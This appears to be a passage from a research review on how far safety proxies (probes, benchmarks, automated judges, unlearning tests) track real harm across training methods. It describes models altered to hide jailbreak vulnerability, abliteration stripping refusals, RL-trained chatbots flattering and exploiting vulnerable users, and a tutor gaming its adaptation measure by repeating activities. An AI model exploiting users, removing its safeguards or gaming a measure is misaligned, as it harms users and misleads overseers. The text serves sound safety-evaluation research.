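Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, studied how much two models can differ when they refuse the same requests. Starting from three small safety-trained models, they deliberately built altered versions that refused harmful requests as reliably as the originals but were much easier to push into compliance. Each cell gives the original model's result, then the altered one's:

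| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Harmful answers after a small, targeted change to activations | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Harmful fine-tuning updates before 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the altered models weren't just fragile in general. On the direct requests, two of the three altered models looked safer than the originals.

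A probe fitted to the original model did not reveal the difference either, because it distinguished refusals from compliant answers and both versions refused. Its AUROC was about 1 on both. The probe could not detect how little it would take to change the model's behaviour.

Ready-made jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) worked better on the altered Llama model than on its original, but worse on the altered Gemma model than on its original. A more intensive automated search for jailbreaks, run only on Llama, succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests for the altered version and 16% for the original. A behavioural test can therefore detect some of the hidden weakness if it searches for failures instead of using a fixed list of prompts.

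Jiang and colleagues also propose a Latent Vulnerability Score, which measures how much safety a model loses for a given amount of change to its activations. The altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals. But an openly harmful model scored near zero because it had no safety left to lose, so a low score is evidence of robustness only if the model's ordinary behaviour is also safe.

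These models prove that the gap can exist, but they don't show that it is common. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same tests on four publicly released safety-trained models, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a significant difference between a targeted change and a random one. It complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after the targeted change and 8 after the random one. The tests also require access to a model's internals, so outside evaluators who can only send prompts can't run them.

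### Three routes to equally harmful models

Models that fail a safety test equally badly can also differ in other ways. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models that had lost their safety training through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or *abliteration*, which edits the weights to remove a direction associated with refusal. All of them scored about 4.5 to 5 on a five-point scale of harmful compliance, whereas the original Qwen model scored 1.04 on one of the benchmarks.

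Kabir and Tiganj then asked the models to assess harmful requests instead of answering them. After reinforcement learning, both models still judged that the requests broke safety policy and that a safe assistant should refuse, about as firmly as the original models did. After supervised fine-tuning, these judgements collapsed. After abliteration, Llama's judgements stayed close to the original's, while Qwen's became somewhat worse.

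A developer might use such a questionnaire to estimate how harmful a model is. This would work on the models trained with supervised fine-tuning, where bad judgements accompanied bad behaviour. After reinforcement learning, the questionnaire would give nearly the same result for a safe model and one that complied with almost every harmful request.

The models also responded differently when the prompt told them to consider safety before answering:

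| Model and training | Harm score | Harm score with safety reminder | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 4.99 | 1.53 | 69.4% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 4.54 | 4.29 | 9.1% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 4.98 | 2.56 | 81.5% |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning badly damaged these models' general ability, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the contrast. Before training, Qwen scored 71.3% on maths and Llama scored 84.6%. Afterwards, both could barely do school maths, and their scores for following instructions had fallen by more than half. They may have failed the questionnaire and ignored the reminder partly because they had trouble with any unfamiliar task, rather than because they had lost their knowledge of safety specifically. A gentler fine-tuning run that left general ability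 intact would help to separate these explanations.

Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair each harmful model by putting the original model's refusal direction back into it. This largely restored refusal after abliteration, partly restored it after reinforcement learning and had almost no effect after supervised fine-tuning. The success with abliteration is unsurprising, since the repair restores what the edit removed. The partial success after reinforcement learning is more informative because, together with the intact judgements, it suggests that the model still represented harm much as before but no longer acted on it in the same way. A single test condition would have hidden these differences, as with the refusals under user pressure in the sycophancy experiments.

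### Benchmark scores and harm after reinforcement learning

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether safety benchmarks can predict, before training begins, which models will pick up bad behaviour. They used GRPO to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and an assistant that answered political questions. Another language model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be.

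Half of the simulated users were easy to exploit. In the advice settings, for instance, they wanted encouragement for a harmful plan such as taking up smoking. The researchers measured how much more each model encouraged or flattered these users than it did the other users, and took the largest gap during training as the model's harm score. They then compared these scores with the models' earlier results on seven safety measures.

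The table gives rank correlations for five model properties. The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A useful benchmark should therefore have a strong negative correlation with harm.

| Property before training | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General ability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
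| DiscrimEval (discrimination) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Most of the benchmarks predicted harm poorly. The sycophancy benchmark predicted it well for the advice chatbot but not for the therapy chatbot, even though the conversations were similar. Models with better DiscrimEval scores did less harm in the therapy setting but more in the political one. DiscrimEval's correlations with harm follow the same pattern as those for model size and general ability, so it may mostly distinguish large models from small ones.

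Eshuijs and colleagues investigated why the effect of model size reversed by changing the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and greater harm. The correlations came close to those in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. The researchers suggest that larger models respond better to explicit signs that a user needs care, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

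With only 11 models, one model can change a correlation substantially, so the researchers recalculated the results leaving out each model in turn. The sycophancy correlation for the advice chatbot stayed between −0.94 and −0.86. For political questions, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to +0.44, so its sign wasn't stable. These values should also fall around the full result of −0.57, but all of them are higher. This suggests an inconsistency in the calculations, so the political result is best treated as unknown.

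Testing the models' initial behaviour did not help much with prediction either. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began therapy training with no gap between the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for half of training, then became more exploitative than the two smaller models. Safety training before GRPO made a difference, because two models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. But neither the benchmarks nor the initial behaviour reliably predicted how long that protection would last.

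### Unlearning as a worked case

*Unlearning* aims to remove the influence of particular data, such as private information or dangerous knowledge, from a trained model. Retraining the model without the data would do this but is usually too expensive. Developers instead fine-tune the existing model to suppress what it learned from the data, and then need to test whether the knowledge is gone.

Researchers have examined these tests more systematically than most safety proxies. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 12 of them on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from its fine-tuning data, so researchers can control which models have seen which facts.

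They judged each test by two criteria. *Faithfulness* is its AUROC for distinguishing 30 models trained on the facts from 30 models that never saw them. *Robustness* concerns models that have gone through unlearning. A good result should survive quantisation, which adds no knowledge. And if the developer trains the model on the forgotten facts again, its score should recover no faster than that of a *retain model*, which is learning them for the first time:

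relearning robustness = rise in retain model's score / rise in unlearned model's score

with a maximum of 1. If the retain model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the unlearned model's from 0.2 to 0.6, the result is 0.5. The faster recovery suggests that the second model still had some of the knowledge when the test gave both models the same score.

Validating a test by faithfulness alone can mislead, because faithfulness compares models that saw the data with models that never did, while unlearning produces models that saw the data and then learned not to reveal it. The *truth ratio*, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, had the highest faithfulness of the 12 tests, at 0.95, but a relearning robustness of only 0.43. Three of the four tests based on membership inference, a method for detecting whether a text was in the training data, also had a faithfulness of at least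 0.92 but scored between 0.48 and 0.56 after quantisation.

The best test overall was *extraction strength*, which measures how much of a text the model needs to see before it can complete the rest. It scored 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.79 for combined robustness. Dorna and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either value is low, to get an overall score of 0.85. Their robustness analysis left out models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that the test did not classify as unlearned, because developers wouldn't rely on a good result in those cases.

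### Twenty tests on 150 unlearned models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the comparison to 20 tests and 150 models from eight unlearning methods. They also changed the robustness criterion. The earlier one penalised a test only when signs of knowledge increased, so a test could get full marks if quantisation simply made the model write worse. Their version for quantisation penalises changes in either direction:

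robustness = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 now gives 0.67 instead of 1. They treated relearning the same way, comparing the changes in the two models' scores.

| Test | Faithfulness, 2025 | Relearning, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Relearning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.891 | 0.770 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.947 | 0.234 |
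| Word overlap with correct answer | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.722 | 0.203 |
| Probability of reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | Not tested | Not tested | 0.648 | 0.013 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Not tested | Not tested | 0.971 | 0.900 |

The truth ratio again combined high faithfulness with poor robustness. Other conclusions changed. The quantisation robustness of Min-K, a membership-inference test, rose from 0.48 in the first study to 0.923 in the second. The new formula alone can't explain this, since it would turn an average of 0.48 into at most about 0.65. The choice of models, or how the researchers scaled the scores, must also have contributed.

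The *Unlearning Depth Score* (UDS) is Lee and colleagues' own test. It uses a full model that knows the facts, a retain model that never saw them and the unlearned model. The researcher gives the full model a question but replaces its activations at one layer with those of the retain model. The correct answer becomes less likely, because the replacement lacks the relevant fact. The researcher then repeats this with activations from the unlearned model and compares the two drops in log-probability:

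erasure at a layer = drop with unlearned model / drop with retain model

The result ranges from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in the retain model. The overall score averages the results across layers, giving more weight to layers where the retain model causes a larger drop.

In one example, the forgotten answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the drops were 0.299 and 1.299, so erasure was 0.23, and the overall score was 0.209. Another internal test, the *logit lens*, passes each layer's activations directly to the model's output stage. Its score of 0.801 would suggest that the knowledge was mostly gone. Lee and colleagues think that unlearning had moved the information into a form that the output stage couldn't read directly but the full model's later layers could still use. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee a better test. CKA,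 which compares the overall arrangement of activations in two models, had the lowest overall score of all 20 tests.

The depth score also varied by question type within a single model. After the model was trained to reply "I don't know", its average score was 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles. For most facts, the training had changed little besides the reply.

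UDS's lead comes from a comparison its inventors ran on one data set and a 1-billion-parameter model. UDS also uses the retain model as a reference, which many of the other tests do not. That advantage can't fully explain the lead, because membership-inference tests with the same reference scored 0.69 to 0.79 overall, compared with 0.951 for UDS. Developers rarely have a retain model, but leaving it out barely changed how UDS ranked the 150 unlearned models. Without it, however, the scores had no fixed scale, so developers couldn't use them to tell whether a single model had forgotten enough.

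A higher forgetting score can also be a worse result. In OpenUnlearning's comparison, the retain model, which never saw the data to be forgotten, scored 0.31 for forgetting, while the GradDiff method scored 0.97. But GradDiff's privacy score was only 0.003, because the model's responses to the forgotten data had become so unlike the retain model's. Continuing to push the forgetting score up would have made it easier to tell that the model had been trained on that data.

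The ranking of unlearning methods depends heavily on such choices. RMU came second of eight methods in OpenUnlearning but sixth in the later study. AltPO was far behind the leaders in OpenUnlearning but came first in the later study. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings without using privacy scores, because calculating those scores requires a retain model. Lee and colleagues included privacy when they chose the settings, which may explain part of the change in ranking.

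## How to test a proxy across interventions

The unlearning studies tested their measures on as many as 150 models, but a developer choosing between training methods needs to know specifically whether the change in the proxy predicts the change in the target. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, explains what it would take to establish this for products built on language models. A company can score each planned change with an automated evaluation or run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. A/B tests are slow, so the company wants to know when the evaluation is enough. A safety developer faces the same choice between a quick probe and a direct measurement of harm.

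### Four kinds of agreement

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid. Applied to a harmfulness probe, they are:

| Claim | Unit | What it means for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | One answer | The probe and human graders agree on which answers are harmful |
| Cross-system | One model | Models with lower average scores do less harm |
| Unit-level surrogacy | One answer within an intervention | Answers with the same score are equally harmful before and after training |
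| Trial-level surrogacy | One intervention | The effect on the score predicts the effect on harm |

Validation studies usually show that a proxy tracks the outcome across outputs or across systems. To decide which interventions to adopt, a developer needs trial-level surrogacy, which means that interventions' effects on the proxy predict their effects on the outcome. Unit-level surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion, isn't enough. It requires that the outcome not depend on the intervention once the proxy is known. Schultzberg proves with two constructed examples that neither kind of surrogacy implies the other.

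In one example, Prentice's criterion holds perfectly. Every intervention raises the surrogate by 1 or 2, and the outcome equals the surrogate times a slope, plus noise. The treatment therefore affects the outcome only through the surrogate. But the slope differs between interventions, and these four cases are equally likely:

| Effect on surrogate | Slope | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
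| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Whether the surrogate rises by 1 or by 2, the intervention is as likely to do harm as good.

In the other example, each intervention adds the same amount directly to the surrogate and to the outcome, which have separate random noise, so an intervention's effect on the surrogate exactly predicts its effect on the outcome. But a treated case and an untreated case with the same surrogate value have different expected outcomes, which violates Prentice's criterion. The developer therefore has to compare interventions with each other, however well a probe works within one of them.

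### The risk of a wrong sign

In Schultzberg's model, every intervention has a true effect on the proxy and a true effect on the target, with higher values better for both. The developer sees only a noisy estimate x of the effect on the proxy, and needs to know

P(effect on target ≤ 0 | observed effect on proxy = x)

This is the risk of adopting a change that does no good or does harm. The developer has to estimate it from earlier interventions for which someone measured both effects.

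Noise in those earlier measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose that the true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6. The true proxy effects have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 = 0.8 of the observed variance is real. The true target effects have a variance of 0.09 and measurement error adds another 0.09, so the real share is 0.5. The squared correlation that the developer observes is then

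0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A developer could wrongly discard a fairly good proxy on this evidence. Subtracting the known error variances before calculating the correlation reduces this risk. In simulations with 200 interventions, a true correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

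Even a fairly good proxy settles few decisions. In the same example, the average intervention improves the proxy by 0.5 percentage points and the target by 0.05. If the effects are normally distributed, the predicted effect on the target is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of about 0.22. An observed proxy gain of 2 points gives a predicted target gain of 0.19 points and a 19% risk that the target doesn't improve. To keep the risk of error at or below 10%, the developer should adopt changes that improve the proxy by at least 2.94 points, reject those that worsen it by at least 3.02, and measure the target directly for everything in between. This rule settles about a fifth of cases, and the rest still need the A/B test.

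### A judge that favours one version

The calculation so far treats the proxy's errors as random. A language model that grades answers can also make systematic errors, and these are especially misleading when they differ between the old version and the new one.

Suppose that 63% of the old version's answers and 65% of the new version's are good. The judge passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. In the last row of the table, it passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar.

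| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 63% | 65% | +2.0 points |
| Passed by a judge that is equally accurate on both | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.7 points |
| Passed by a judge that is less accurate on the new version | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

If the judge's error rates are the same across versions, they only shrink the measured effect, but a three-point difference in one error rate reverses its sign. In that case, testing more answers would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. If the developer knows only that the judge's error rates differ by at most three points between versions, an observed effect of −0.25 could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

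This is a serious problem for safety training, which often changes the style of answers as well as their content. In the lie-detector experiments, changing the judge's instructions changed how much deception seemed to rise, and a smaller true effect could have gone undetected. Schultzberg proposes having people label samples from both versions and estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each.

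### Whether the next intervention resembles the last ones

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from an archive of experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the target was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 interventions, the corrected squared correlation was 0.023. To keep the risk within 10%, a headline's rating would have had to improve by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so under the rule all 183 interventions needed an A/B test.

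The result probably reflects a real difference between clarity and clicks, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point. Noise can't explain it, because both effects were measured fairly precisely. The example shows that the rule defaults to direct measurement when a proxy is poor, but it provides little evidence about better-matched proxies.

The approach assumes that the past interventions and the next one are random draws from the same population, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. Pooling different kinds of intervention can create a relationship between proxy and target that exists in none of them. Suppose one group of interventions has average effects of −3 on both proxy and target, and another has average effects of +3. Within each group, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The squared correlation is zero in each group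 but 0.81 in the pooled data. In a simulation with one strong and one weak group, a pooled rule with a 5% limit on errors was wrong for 10.6% of the changes it approved in the weak group.

A new training method violates the assumption almost by definition. A hundred runs of DPO on fixed pairs are good evidence about the next such run, but a loss that changes the activations a probe scores may affect the score and the harm through a different mechanism than DPO does. Having a few unusual methods in the records would not necessarily reveal this problem. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of interventions came from a group with a weaker link between proxy and target. The estimated overall correlation was nearly right, but 26% of the approved changes failed to help, when the limit was 10%.

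Records can also be incomplete. If a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an informal check, the usual correction for noise may subtract more variance than remains in the data. In one such case, the corrected estimate of the squared correlation was 1, when the true value was 0.6. Published safety methods are probably a selected sample too, because researchers seldom write up interventions that looked bad on the first proxy they tried.

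The problem gets worse once a company uses the proxy to decide what to release, because it stops measuring the target for the changes it adopts, where mistakes matter most. Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each round and adopts about 19 without an A/B test. From the seventh round, large improvements in the proxy began to bring smaller and smaller benefits, as might happen if developers learned to exploit the evaluation. The share of adopted changes that did not help rose to 31%, although the rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

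Randomised audits solved most of this problem. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would have adopted based on the proxy alone, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within about four rounds. The selection has to be random so that the audited changes represent the rest. A safety developer could do the same by directly grading the answers of a random share of the models that a probe has cleared, preferably before release.

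### Choosing between proxies

A developer with several candidate proxies might rank them by how well their effects have tracked the target in the past. But if the developer measures the proxy and the target on the same answers, the random errors in the two measurements will be correlated. A sample that happens to contain unusually harmful answers will raise both the probe's score and the harm rating, even if the intervention did nothing. This is dangerous for Schultzberg's rule because it makes the proxy look better than it is. An error correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated squared correlation from 0.6 to 0.98 and pushed the error rate above its limit.

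For ranking proxies, the same shared error can be useful. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online fashion retailer Zalando, and gives this example:

| Candidate | Covariance of true effects | Covariance of random errors | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A is the better of the two proxies and leads by 0.8 before correction. Subtracting the shared error is correct in principle, but it reduces the lead to 0.2. The noise from having few experiments doesn't shrink, so it is more likely to reverse their order. Ranking the two as reliably as before would take 16 times as many experiments.

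This works only if better proxies also share more random error with the target. At Zalando they tended to, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on that archive, the uncorrected method put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, and the most aggressive correction only 64.3%. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated data, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2%, behind nearly all the corrections. The target was also noisy, with only about a tenth of its observed variation reflecting true effects. With a more precise target and many more experiments, correction can help.

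The result doesn't contradict Schultzberg's, because choosing the best available proxy and deciding whether it is good enough are different tasks. The second task requires knowing how strongly the proxy and the outcome are actually related, and shared error distorts estimates of that. When Provenzano made and evaluated decisions on the same customers, shared error raised the apparent payoff from the uncorrected ranking from 0.249 to 0.562. AI developers can avoid this distortion by computing the probe's score on one random half of the answers and grading harm on the other. Shared error also reflects how closely score and harm agree on individual answers, and a new training method may break that agreement.

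### What to hold equal

Comparisons between interventions also depend on what the researcher holds equal. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, compared two ways of weakening refusal in the model Gemma-2-9B. One switched off selected sparse-autoencoder features at a single layer. The other shifted the activations along one refusal direction, which researchers commonly do at every layer. The researchers asked which method produced more harmful answers for the same amount of change to the activations. A larger effect from the features would suggest that they control refusal more specifically.

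The table gives the rate of coherent harmful answers with the feature method minus the rate with the direction, in percentage points:

| Relative size of change | Same total size | Same size and layer | Same size, layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

The features looked more efficient when the two methods were matched only on total size, because the direction's effect was spread thinly over all the layers. When both were applied at the same layer, the direction was more effective. When Luo and colleagues chose strengths that produced similar rates of harmful answers, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. They didn't repeat the single-layer comparison on other models, including larger ones, so the reversal is established only for this model.

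Two training methods can be matched on number of updates, distance from the starting model or reduction in harm, but rarely on all three at once. If one method damages a probe more than the other, the developer needs to know whether it would still do so if both reduced harm by the same amount. Reporting several comparisons, each matched on a different measure, is safer than choosing one.

The same experiments include a real case of a judge whose accuracy depends on the intervention. After a large feature intervention on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, one automated judge counted 47.7% of answers as harmful. Another, which checked whether the answer carried out the request, counted 0.8%. For the refusal direction, the same judges counted 42.3% and 36.3%. Checking their agreement only on the refusal direction would have given little reason to doubt either judge.

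### A measure that is safe to report but not to optimise

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, trained a language-model tutor to score well on a measure of how it adapts to learners. The tutor plans five activities, and the measure averages scores from −1 to 1 for how well the choices in each activity suit the learner. For the 30 weakest cases, training raised the average from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 people with training in education, who didn't know which plans had changed, lowered their ratings from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

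Much of this effect inversion comes from how the measure is calculated. If the best activity scores 0.8 and the next best 0.6, repeating the best one five times gives an average of 0.8, and any variety lowers it. The trained model repeated its choices in all 200 new cases. Improving the individual scores would not prevent this, because the measure does not score the sequence as a whole. When the researchers rescored the plans for a learner who progresses between activities, the trained model's advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse.

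They conclude that a measure can validly describe existing behaviour and still be unsafe to optimise, because optimisation produces behaviour that nobody examined during validation. The argument is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence that this measure was valid before training. It did not correlate significantly with the educators' ratings of the original plans, although 90% of those ratings were 4 or 5, which left little variation to explain. The trained model also copied generic descriptions from its training data, which may account for part of the drop. The original plans came from a different model, Gemini. An untrained version of the tutor scored about the same as Gemini on the measure, but no educator rated the untrained tutor's plans.

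Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's most practical advice is to work out what a model with a perfect score would do before training on a measure. For example, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests. They also recommend reporting measures that aren't used in training, such as the amount of repetition. In the harmfulness experiments, one such measure, the share of safe prompts that a model still answered, revealed the drawback of long training.

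### Testing one change at a time

Machine-learning researchers have faced this problem before with measures meant to predict how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image networks and tested over 40 such measures. They varied seven settings, including the network's depth, the learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). For each setting, they calculated how well a measure ranked networks that differed only in that setting, using a correlation that runs from −1 (a reversed ranking) to 1 (a perfect one).

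| Measure | Depth | Dropout | Learning rate | All networks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (sensitivity to small weight changes) | 0.816 | −0.359 | 0.716 | 0.400 |
| Inverse margin (how narrowly the right answer wins) | 0.758 | −0.593 | 0.234 | 0.124 |
| Path norm (size of weights along paths through the network) | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.373 |

Sharpness looks useful overall, but it ranks networks the wrong way round when only dropout changes. A single setting can also produce a high overall correlation. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captured depth and was otherwise random would have an overall correlation of 0.362, but would average only 0.11 across the seven settings. They also warn that a setting can be a common cause of the measure and the result.

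Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averaging over settings still hides failures. They judged 24 measures by their worst case, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time under at least one intervention, so none did better than chance by this standard. But most were reliable when only the amount of training data changed. A measure can therefore be useful within a limited class of interventions if its users know the limits.

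A measure that works on every setting in one study can still fail in another. In a 2019 study, the path norm had a positive correlation for all seven settings. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained another image network with two common optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. At the same learning rate, the path norm was around 100,000 with one optimiser and around 0.1 with the other, though the error on new images barely changed. Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a new measure to test it against such small changes first.

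### A validation protocol

These results suggest a procedure for a developer who wants to use a proxy on more than one training method:

1. **Name the intervention class.** Before looking at results, write down which methods, models, data and training lengths the claim covers, and what change would fall outside it. Fix the target and the acceptable error rate at the same time.
2. **Hold out a whole method.** Fit the probe and its alarm threshold using the other methods, predict what will happen to harm under the held-out one, and then check. Repeat with each method held out in turn, and report the worst result as well as the average. In the harmfulness experiments, tests on DPO and the detached rewards alone would have missed the damage that the attached loss does to the original probe.
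3. **Measure the target directly.** Give the original and trained models the same prompts, including ones that resemble the training data, and grade their new answers. Have people check the judge on both models. Record refusals of safe requests and incoherent answers too.
4. **Report original and refitted detectors.** Score the original probe at its original threshold, then a refitted one, and give the rates of missed harm and false alarms as well as the AUROC. If the deployed monitor will use the original probe, that result decides.
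5. **Repeat after each change of method.** A switch from fixed pairs to fresh samples, or from a detached to an attached score, calls for a new test. Between tests, audit a random share of the models that the proxy has cleared.

The main difficulty is the number of training runs required. Suppose that a proxy fails on one in ten of the methods a developer might use. It would pass on all of three randomly chosen methods 73% of the time, and the developer would need to test 29 to bring that below 5%. Few developers have tried that many distinct methods, and nobody picks them at random. Estimating Schultzberg's rule takes even more data. With 100 past interventions, the estimated rule exceeded its 5% error limit in 20% of simulations, and with 400 it still did so in 6%. A developer with a handful of methods can show that a proxy fails, since one clear failure is enough, but can't reliably estimate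 the risk for the next method. It makes sense to begin with the method most likely to break the proxy.

Measuring the target also takes many graded answers. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat a developer's intentions as a large set of separate requirements, each with its own test and pass mark. They train a model on some requirements and check it on others drawn at random. Checking 60 new requirements with 35 examples of each takes 2,100 graded answers. A model that missed the pass mark by more than 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on over 10% of all requirements would then pass every check less than 5% of the time. Estimating how much worse the model does on unseen requirements is harder, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many requirements. If the developer uses the results to choose or adjust the model, the guarantee no longer holds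 and they need new requirements. It also covers only the kinds of requirement in the set the developer drew from.

No version of this protocol can validate a proxy for a target that nobody can measure. A developer worried about lies that experts can't recognise could test a detector on lies that a model was told to tell, or on models deliberately trained to deceive. But both are substitutes for the real target, and nobody has tested whether a detector that works on them also works on lies that experts can't recognise. The dishonesty probes did much worse on MASK than on instructed lies, even though researchers can label both. An alarm from such a detector is still a good reason to investigate, but a developer can't calculate how much the absence of an alarm should reassure them.
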